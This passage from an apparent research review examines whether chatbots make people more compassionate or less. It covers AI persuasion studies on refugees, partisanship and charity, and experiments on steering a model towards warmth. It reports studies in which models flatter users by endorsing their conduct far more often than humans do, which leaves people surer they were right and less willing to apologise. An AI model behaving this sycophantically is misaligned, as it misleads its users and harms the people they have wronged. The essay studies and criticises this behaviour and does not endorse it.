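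The role-play had twelve exchanges and the other conversations about refugees had six, so its larger effect may be partly due to its length. Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted for how long people chatted and still found that the role-play increased support. Demand effects, in which participants guess a study's purpose and answer to suit it, are harder to rule out, especially since participants had answered the same questions beforehand. A third experiment, with another 554 people in the UK, left out the first round of questions. The role-play group still scored 7.7 points higher on support than the control group (0.36 SD), so the repeated questions don't explain the effect, but participants could still have guessed the experiment's purpose.

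### Redrawing the line between "us" and "them"

People tend to favour members of their own group. In recategorisation, a persuader tries to use this tendency by redefining the group to include people who were outside it. A football fan who would otherwise ignore an injured stranger may stop to help after noticing that the stranger is wearing a scarf from the fan's own team.

In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 White Americans each complete five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. For one group, the chatbot described immigrants from Latin America and other residents as sharing a single American identity. For a second group, it described the immigrants as both American and Latin American. For a third, it stressed differences and conflict, and for a control group, it discussed technology.

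Both inclusive versions made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 SD. Neither made people significantly more likely to agree that immigrants were simply Americans like everyone else. The divisive version had no significant effect on how people categorised immigrants. This is mildly reassuring, since anyone could use the same technique to set groups against each other.

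People who heard about a single American identity were also more willing than the control group to take action for immigrants, such as signing a petition (0.24 SD). This result is fragile because willingness to act did not differ significantly across the four groups in an overall test, and because the researchers excluded people who could not say afterwards what the chatbot had mainly talked about. That removed 35% of the single-identity group but only 2% of the control group. The rule they had registered in advance would have removed 65%, so they loosened it. Like uneven dropout, such uneven exclusions can bias the comparison, because the people who recognised the message may have been more attentive, or more sympathetic to immigrants from the start.

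### Meeting political opponents

According to contact theory, people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group, particularly if they cooperate as equals towards a common goal with the support of an institution. But people avoid such meetings. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly by offering 608 American Democrats and Republicans a choice between discussing immigration with a political opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death. The researchers varied the time spent contemplating death until each person found the two options equally unappealing. On average, talking to a human opponent was as unappealing as 9.7 minutes of contemplating death, while talking to a chatbot playing an opponent was as unappealing as 5.1 minutes.

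A chatbot might therefore provide some of the benefits of contact, such as correcting misperceptions, to people who would refuse real contact. In a second study, Democrats underestimated by about 1.5 standard deviations how much Republicans value environmentally friendly products. After ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, the 500 participants guessed the other party's views more accurately and felt 4.3 points warmer towards its members on a scale from 0 to 100.

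The chatbots had this effect even though they were inaccurate. The one playing a Republican expressed less environmental concern than real Republicans do, but its portrayal was still closer to the truth than most Democrats' beliefs. However, the chatbot could mislead someone who already understood Republicans well.

That study had no control group, but one by Lira Luttges and colleagues had two. They assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot about environmental policy, debate cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or play Space Invaders. Afterwards, average warmth towards Republicans was 29 out of 100 in the first group and 17 in each of the others, a difference of nearly 0.6 SD. This is a large effect for a ten-minute conversation, although the first group still felt cold towards Republicans on average.

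The researchers think new information matters more than friendliness. The political chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbots mainly in making points that contradicted stereotypes, and in the second study, people whose guesses became more accurate also tended to become warmer. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary information and friendliness separately.

### When moderation isn't sympathy

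Other chatbots are meant to bring people's opinions closer together. In the first experiment of *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans rated how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment included only people who had not chosen the midpoint (keep support at its current level). GPT-4o talked with each participant for up to six minutes, either arguing for the midpoint or encouraging the view they already held. Arguing for the midpoint moved people 0.39 points (about 0.42 SD) closer to it than encouraging their existing view did.

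Participants who heard the case for the midpoint said they understood people with opposing views better, but they did not like those people any more. Moderating a view also isn't the same as becoming more sympathetic. If someone wanted to give Ukraine everything it needed and the chatbot persuaded them to support less aid, that would count as a success, but it wouldn't be greater sympathy for Ukrainians. People with strongly pro-Ukraine views were in fact more likely to moderate them.

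### Do people act differently?

The refugee experiments measured only what people said. Jeboda and colleagues let participants sign up for emails from three organisations that help immigrants. Participants signed up for an average of 0.30 of them after hearing about a single American identity, compared with 0.27 in the control group. Sign-ups were so rare that these results are consistent with the conversation having any effect from cutting them by half to raising them by three-quarters.

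Lira Luttges and colleagues found a clearer change. They had 1,069 partisans talk to a chatbot for five minutes, either about how the other party views immigration or about cats and dogs. Participants then chose between talking to a real political opponent for three minutes and contemplating death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they chose. After the political chatbot, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% after the other one. The political chatbot made people more willing to talk to an opponent, but the comparison does not show whether those who agreed were kinder or listened better.

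In a second experiment, this time about immigration, Walter used a dictator game to measure generosity towards opponents. Each participant first chatted with an AI, chatted with a person who was trying to persuade them, or read a list of arguments. All three groups gave an average of between 20 and 25 cents of a dollar to someone with the opposite view, and the differences between groups were not significant. There was no group without persuasion, so all three methods might have increased giving equally, or none of them might have.

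Chatbots can change people's behaviour when used to persuade them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a persuasive conversation about it. However, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. People who learnt more from a conversation tended to change their views more, but they were not noticeably more likely to sign. A rise in stated support for refugees is therefore a poor guide to how many people would host one.

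### Giving to charity

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) had 1,952 Americans divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the most effective in the world. A conversation with an AI that argued for the foundation raised its share by 46.6% compared with a control conversation. A later version of the paper, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports an increase of 45.9% among 1,949 people. These percentages are relative, so if the control group gave the foundation 30 cents, the AI group would have given about 44.

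This change in behaviour may save lives, but it isn't greater generosity, because participants were dividing a fixed sum between two charities and every extra cent for malaria came from a cause they already cared about. A woman who moves 14 cents from a local hospice to mosquito nets may have come to care more about distant strangers, or she may have already cared about them and learnt where her money does most good. The conversation also shifted people's moral attitudes about charitable giving, which suggests that it affected more than their opinion of one organisation.

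*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK study in which Claude was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The 18 canvassers, from a fundraising firm, held 1,020 text conversations. They were paid £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive.

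A large ratio can still mean small amounts of money, since 30p is three times 10p. The canvassers also had to use text chat, without the voice and face a fundraiser can use on a doorstep. So the result shows that AI can outdo paid professionals at getting people to give money in writing, but not that Claude would beat them on a doorstep.

Part of the reason may be that AI can provide a lot of information quickly. In the same team's experiments on political opinions, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But this may not explain the donations, because learning was unrelated to signing petitions.

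People can also give more without feeling more sympathy. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in how optimistic, authoritative and emotional they were. These personalities had no overall effect on donation decisions. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and felt less attached to the cause, yet still tended to donate more, perhaps out of guilt. Measuring only donations would miss these negative effects.

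Sympathy does seem to matter in other cases. *Who's asking?*, an account of fundraising research from the Chicago Booth business school, reports that AI fundraisers do better when they tell a story in the first person, while human fundraisers do better in the third person. The difference in donations came from how much concern people felt, not from how credible they found the fundraiser.

### Does the change last?

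Warmth towards opponents fades quickly. In their final study, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,104 Democrats talk to a chatbot for five minutes. Straight afterwards, those who had talked to a Republican chatbot were 9.8 points warmer towards Republicans than those who had discussed cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1.0 point and not significant. Many people gave ratings close to zero, and a method better suited to such data suggests that about a fifth of the effect remained. Combining this study with a follow-up of the earlier one gives an effect of 0.12 standard deviations after a week, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

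The effect of the refugee role-play may last longer. Two weeks after Bashardoust and colleagues' third experiment, support for refugees was still 5.9 points higher in the role-play group than in the control group, about three-quarters of the original difference. But the margin of error was about 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four kinds of conversation. They estimate that a conclusive test would need about 200 people in each group, roughly twice as many as they had.

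The best evidence of a lasting change comes from the Ukraine experiment. Roughly a month later, Walter invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions. About 70% took part, and those who had heard the case for the midpoint were still significantly closer to it. The disguise makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researcher.

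Perhaps a new opinion lasts longer than a new feeling, since a person can remember an argument after the mood has passed. If so, any increase in compassion from a conversation may be short-lived. But these experiments differed in many other ways, including the topic and length of the conversation, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

A donation can't fade in the same way, because the charity keeps the money. But one donation doesn't show whether the donor will give again next month, when no chatbot is asking.

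### Is a conversation better than a text?

A charity can check every word of a leaflet before anyone reads it, so there is little reason to use a chatbot unless it works better. Bashardoust and colleagues gave one group a flyer of facts about refugees. The role-play increased support by 7.5 points more than the flyer in the UK and 8.4 points more in Kenya. None of the other conversations did significantly better than the flyer. However, the flyer contained no story, which made it a weak comparison for the role-play. A gripping first-person account of fleeing home would be a fairer comparison and might work just as well as the role-play.

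Two experiments compared a chatbot with a text containing the same material. In *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), 17 Japanese students worked in small groups to plan how Japanese and Chinese students could share a dormitory. Nine talked to a chatbot that spoke for three Chinese students who had already discussed the task, and eight read a document based on that discussion. Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and by 0.3 with the document, but with so few participants the difference was not significant. Attitudes improved in both conditions. Some participants relied on the chatbot to work out what the Chinese students would think, which is counterproductive if people learn to take another's perspective by making the effort themselves.

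Walter's second experiment was much larger, with about 280 people in each of the three groups. The chatbot, the human persuaders and the text all used the same list of arguments about immigration. The text moved people towards the middle at least as much as the chatbot did, and none of the differences between the three methods was significant. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but enjoyment did not predict whether they changed their minds. Among people who talked to the chatbot, those who heard more arguments moved less. The chatbot may have argued too much, or kept producing arguments for people who were resisting.

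The charity experiment is the best evidence in favour of conversation. White and colleagues report that the dialogue raised the malaria foundation's share by about 46%, compared with 28.7% for an AI-written message. The message took a minute to read and achieved about three-fifths of the dialogue's effect. In a conversation, the AI can answer a particular donor's objection, such as a fear that the money will never arrive, while in a message it has to guess what the objection will be.

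AI can also write charity appeals. In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) showed about 1,300 Americans short appeals for cancer charities and let them keep or donate a 10-cent bonus. Participants gave slightly more in response to AI-written appeals than to human ones, and didn't know which were which. The human writers were behavioural science students and members of the public, not professional fundraisers.

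### A changed view or a more compassionate person?

Even if all of these results are correct, they may not show that people became more compassionate. Each chatbot was meant to produce a particular change, and the researchers mostly measured whether people changed in that direction. The same technology can persuade people to buy a product or change their vote. If Ruth supports refugees more after the role-play, she may have become more compassionate, or she may have changed only her opinion about refugees and still walk past Martin on the stairs.

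I find this objection mostly right about the evidence so far, but it can go too far.

Compassion for one group is valuable even if it doesn't extend to others. A refugee family benefits from being taken in even if their host is short-tempered with his colleagues. Sympathy for particular people may also grow into a more general compassion, since someone who has imagined one stranger's life finds it easier to imagine another's.

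That last possibility can be tested by also measuring sympathy for a group the chatbot never mentioned. Suppose a role-play about refugees raises support for them by 8 points. If sympathy for homeless people stays the same, the role-play has changed a view on one issue. If it rises by 4 points, something more general has changed. If it falls, people may have moved their concern from one group to another, much as the charity participants moved their money.

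A convincing trial would need several weeks of conversations about many kinds of people. Control groups could spend the same time reading first-person stories or talking to a chatbot about something neutral. Months later, a different organisation with no visible link to the study could ask all participants for a small favour or a donation from their own money. Total giving would be a better measure than how people divide a fixed sum. Partners or friends could also report on how participants treat them.

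Such a trial would have to be large. The role-play's effect on support for refugees was 0.36 SD in the third experiment. Detecting an effect half that size (0.18 SD) on support for other groups with 80% power would take about 480 people per arm, roughly five times as many as that experiment had.

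## Can a chatbot make people less considerate of others?

A chatbot probably can make people less considerate, at least briefly. People who discuss a quarrel with an AI that takes their side come away surer that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose AI criticises them. But nobody has yet shown that they then treat the other person worse, and an experiment that used a neutral AI for comparison found no loss of perspective-taking. The chatbots that raised support for refugees had instructions to do so. Without such instructions, a chatbot may simply side with the user.

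### One quarrel, two replies

Suppose Ruth promised to drive Martin to a physiotherapy appointment. After a bad week at work, she texted him an hour beforehand to cancel. He missed the appointment, and when they next met he barely spoke to her. She describes this to a chatbot and asks whether she did anything wrong.

A sycophantic AI might reply that she had every right to rest, that looking after herself isn't selfish, and that Martin shouldn't punish her for having limits. A balanced AI might agree that she was entitled to be tired, but add that a man with a broken hip can't easily find another lift in an hour. It might also suggest that he may have been in pain on the stairs rather than angry, and ask whether he has managed to rebook.

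The first reply narrows Ruth's view mainly by leaving things out, since it describes Martin only as someone who is being unfair. Little in it is plainly false. It also removes a doubt that might have led her to go downstairs and apologise. Martin loses a neighbour's help, and Ruth may lose one of the few people she could have rung in a crisis.

But the AI has only Ruth's account. If Martin had shouted at her the day before and she left that out, the first reply might be the fairer one. Some people also blame themselves for everything and need to hear that they did nothing wrong. Agreement is sycophantic only when the AI would have agreed whether or not the user was right, so researchers can't measure sycophancy just by counting how often an AI agrees.

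### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people, using about 3,000 requests for personal advice with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists. The human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models did so far more often, and the abstract gives the overall gap as 49%. The charts measure the gap from the human rate, which suggests that the 49% means percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the asker's actions or plans in nearly 90% of cases.

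These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies. When Cheng and colleagues counted every reply, two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed askers less often than people did, according to their 2025 preprint.

The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the forum decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. A human commenter replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". Because the team chose only posters the forum had condemned, the result doesn't show how often the models condemn people who did nothing wrong. The team tested models available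 in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

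Afterwards, participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much the sycophantic AI changed these ratings compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
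| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. But they had been asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so some may simply have passed on the AI's verdict.

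The third experiment was more realistic, and its effects were smaller. Willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower with the sycophantic AI, a difference of about 0.26 SD when calculated from the published margin of error. The experiment measured what people said they should do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised.

The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. This fits the idea that sycophancy works by leaving out the other person's side. But the two AIs also gave different verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether the omission or the verdict changed people's minds.

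Making the replies friendlier or changing the label that said who wrote them did not change the effect. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much. They rarely noticed the bias. In written comments on the live conversations, 7% of people with the sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the disapproving AI.

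The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral AI. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations, so it resembled products people were using. The other version condemned users whatever they had done, which no popular product does. For the live conversations, the researchers also sought quarrels in which either side might have a good case. If Ruth had behaved reasonably, an AI that persuaded her to apologise would have made her feel guiltier without making her more considerate.

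### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had GPT-4o write each reply, then removed any affirming language in a second step. Their five studies involved 3,075 American adults.

The first study asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They valued understanding and care (0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support (0.54 SD) and for recognising their strengths (0.73 SD) than the others rated theirs, but no higher for information. So agreement gave people the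 kinds of support they usually want from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative whom they would normally ask for advice, then talked to an AI about their problem. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected that making that person understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). People who feel this way might not call a friend or relative who would have told them to apologise. But the researchers measured only expectations, and the effect on expected effort is small, with a p-value of 0.03.

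The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, or a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, and the rest had no AI conversations. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. This difference (0.20 SD) is what you would see if about one person in five chose an answer one step lower. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The sycophantic AI also took 0.37 points, on a seven-point scale, off the gap between how inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI.

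Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the AI changed their standard of comparison. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, mostly because people rated the AI higher. In a mediation analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people who had just argued with a friend gave low ratings both for how well others understood them and for their social life.

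The study also can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys, and people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys. Perhaps the neutral AI raised satisfaction by helping people think through their quarrels. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome too, though the team had registered it in advance.

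People can also be less satisfied with their friends without being less considerate towards them, and the outcomes closest to consideration showed little change. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than the other AIs', but three weeks of it had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. It also did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person or the people they knew.

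### Why do the two teams disagree?

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction was lower because people who discussed their quarrels with a sycophantic AI came to think worse of those they had quarrelled with. They ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral AI did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

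The results probably differ partly because the studies used different controls. Going from disapproval to agreement is a bigger change than going from neutrality to agreement. If a neutral AI would have left people halfway between Cheng and colleagues' two groups, the effect on willingness to repair in the live conversations would have been only 0.13 SD. An experiment with 1,099 people in two equal groups would miss an effect of that size about four times in ten. But the effect on people's belief that they were right was about 0.63 SD, and even half of that would be easy to detect.

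The outcomes also differed, since Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, while participants in the additional experiment answered questions about the other person's. Ruth could decide that she had done nothing wrong without deciding that Martin had, so both results could be correct. The task is less likely to explain the different results, because both teams studied single conversations about conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues found the effect with both imagined and real quarrels.

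A less reassuring possibility is that people take neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues found that they often did, and left out a neutral condition for that reason. If someone describes what she did and the AI raises no objection, she may conclude that there is none. In that case, the sycophantic and neutral AIs in the additional experiment may have made people equally sure of themselves, and an AI would have to bring up the other person's side to do any good.

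Researchers could test whether chatbots make people less considerate by having people either discuss a quarrel with an affirming, neutral or critical AI or only think about it, and asking everyone about blame, perspective and willingness to apologise before and after. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study included all three kinds of AI, but the group without an AI had nothing to do between surveys, and the published results don't include a measure of willingness to apologise.

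### Why users choose the sycophantic version

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

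The result may overstate how much people want flattery. Each conversation lasted only three rounds, and a second step edited out the neutral AI's friendlier phrases, which may have made it sound stilted. But in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, too, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

People might choose differently if they noticed the sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses ChatGPT users' own accounts. Some users found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Some feared that constant validation could make people feel justified in cutting off relationships, while others said that validation had improved their mental health.

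These preferences matter because developers train models partly on users' ratings. If raters comparing two replies to the same message more often pick the one that takes their side, training makes such replies more common for everyone, including the 45% who preferred a different style. An unresolved quarrel may also harm someone like Martin, who never rates anything. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, and neither would letting users choose an AI's style if most of them choose the sycophantic one.

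Memory may make the problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues' AIs did not retain earlier conversations, but many products now store information about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, found that giving models a stored profile of the user tended to make them more agreeable. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement rose by 45%.

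### Can an AI disagree without driving people away?

In the three-week study, people who used the neutral or challenging AI found their conversations less helpful, felt less understood and felt less good afterwards than people who used the sycophantic AI. A company that judged its product by those ratings would conclude that making it less sycophantic had made it worse, even though the neutral AI's users were more satisfied with their social lives.

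Still, developers may not have to choose between warmth and candour. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, criticism in the tone of a close friend affected participants' judgement of a dispute about as much as criticism in a machine-like tone. The friendly tone also increased trust in the critical AI's integrity more than trust in the sycophantic AI's. An AI could sympathise with Ruth about her week and still ask how Martin got on. But participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute, and friendly criticism may be harder to take every evening for a month.

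### Does treating AI as human lower people's regard for each other?

A chatbot might also make people less considerate without discussing a quarrel. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when a machine seems to have feelings, people begin to see machines and humans as similar. Because people still attribute less of a mind to the machine, they come to attribute less of one to humans too.

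In one experiment, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and gave more support to harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 7). In another, 651 people read about an AI therapist, an AI that diagnosed illnesses, or a simple survey tool. Those who read about the therapist attributed about 0.2 SD less humanity to people in general than the other two groups did. The diagnostic AI, which seemed intelligent but without feelings, had no such effect.

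Kim and McGill also measured a real choice. They had 280 people read an article that either described AI as capable of empathy or stressed its emotional limits. Participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. Among those who had read about empathetic AI, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of those who had read about AI's emotional limits.

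However, the article about AI's limits praised the "intrinsic human empathy" that machines lack. Without a neutral article for comparison, we can't tell whether that article raised readers' regard for people or the other lowered it. An experiment with 451 people supports the theory better. The dancing robot lowered ratings of people's humanity when its abilities seemed comparable to a human's, but raised them when it was also described as having X-ray and thermal vision. Kim and McGill think such powers remind people that the robot is a different kind of thing. If so, companies could reduce the risk by drawing attention to what makes an AI unlike a person.

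A workplace safety review, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, already cites experimental evidence of this kind when it warns that humanlike AI could affect how managers treat workers. But in the four experiments described here, participants only watched a robot or read about AI and did not talk with either.

Conversation may not have the same effect. In the Singapore experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, participants saw ChatGPT as more alive after five days of friendly chat than after five days of journaling (0.33 SD), but not as significantly more humanlike. The experiment had only 52 participants, so it could have missed a small increase in how humanlike ChatGPT seemed.

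## Does emotionally warm design make people dependent?

Warm design makes people somewhat more attached to a chatbot, but no experiment has shown that it makes them dependent the way people depend on nicotine or gambling. The best evidence is a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. People who talked to warmer versions of a model were sadder when their conversations ended than people who talked to colder versions, even though the warmer versions lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them.

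### How to turn warmth up and down

Researchers usually change a chatbot's personality with written instructions. But nobody knows how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly", and users can undo the instructions by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, the relationship-seeking of models given written instructions fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector instead.

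A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

λ is the dose. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the steering vector was 0.4 and 0.6. A dose of 0.5 would change the activations to 2.2 and −0.7, and a dose of −1 would change them to 1.6 and −1.6. The later layers work from the changed numbers, so the model writes a different reply. Real steering vectors contain thousands of numbers.

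To find those numbers, the team had three language models write thousands of examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. The team then trained the vector until adding it made Llama 3.1 more likely to produce the relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

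The trial used five evenly spaced doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), so the team could plot a dose-response curve and see whether each effect kept growing, levelled off or reversed. In a check with 297 people, each step up in dose made the replies seem more relationship-seeking by about the same amount, and hardly less coherent.

But the doses are less exact than those of a drug. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effects of steering vectors vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. The vector also changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used only weaker doses, but some of the apparent effect of warmth may still come from agreement.

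### Liking and wanting

The main trial had 2,028 UK adults (2,026 in another version of the paper, which differs slightly in several figures). They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a dose, a subject (emotional topics or UK politics), and an AI that either could or couldn't remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

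Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The team measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking each week how sad people felt that their conversations were over.

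The table compares the warm versions (doses above zero) with the cold ones (doses below zero), and emotional topics with political ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm AI, compared with cold | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
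| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wish for AI company in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

These figures don't show how ratings changed over the month. After the first session, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed because the warm AI's rating fell by about 3 points and the cold AI's rose by slightly more. Developers often train models on ratings of single exchanges, which therefore measure warmth's appeal when it is strongest.

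Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. This may show that they had become attached to it, but not that their need for it had been growing all month, since people can be sad to lose something for good without minding a short break from it.

Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the AI each week, especially if it was warm. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which the excitement fades but understanding deepens.

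Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. But the reliance questions were about acting on the AI's advice, and a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

### The strongest dose was not the most attractive

Most effects peaked at a dose of 0.5. People found this version the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most likely to see it as a friend. These effects were weaker at the full dose of 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine displays too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. Because the study tested only five doses, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

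The team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a dose of 0.27. If the same curve applies to commercial products, making them a little warmer would increase attachment, but making them much warmer might reduce it. This is uncertain because the estimate relies on another AI's ratings of written replies, and because a more capable model might be able to express strong emotion without putting people off.

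### Saying goodbye

People may exaggerate their attachment in a questionnaire, so Kirk and colleagues also measured participants' behavior. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but did not increase their pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points compared with 36).

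However, some people who said goodbye may just have been polite or curious. Even among people who had talked to the AI only once, 28% said goodbye. People with a warm AI were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with a cold one, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps to see how such an unfriendly AI would respond. Of those, 16% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people who said goodbye to other versions.

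### A brief lift in mood and no lasting benefit

Immediately after a conversation, people who had talked to a warm AI were in a slightly better mood than those who had talked to a cold one (2.9 points on a 100-point scale), but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end of the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The margins of error were about 0.08 SD, so a large benefit or harm from warmth is unlikely over this period.

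The topic did make a small difference. People who discussed their feelings ended up 0.06 SD lower in emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.09 SD in the other version of the paper). Assuming an SD of 20 points on the WHO-5 wellbeing scale, 0.06 SD is 1.2 points, the average drop if three in ten people lowered one answer by one step.

To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who had discussed their feelings for a month were no better or worse off than this group, while those who had discussed politics were better off. They conclude that emotional conversations probably did not harm people directly, but took the place of something more useful.

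This conclusion has two problems. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so people willing to commit to a month might have improved anyway. A paid daily routine might also be good for people, in which case the emotional conversations could have done harm that cancelled out that benefit.

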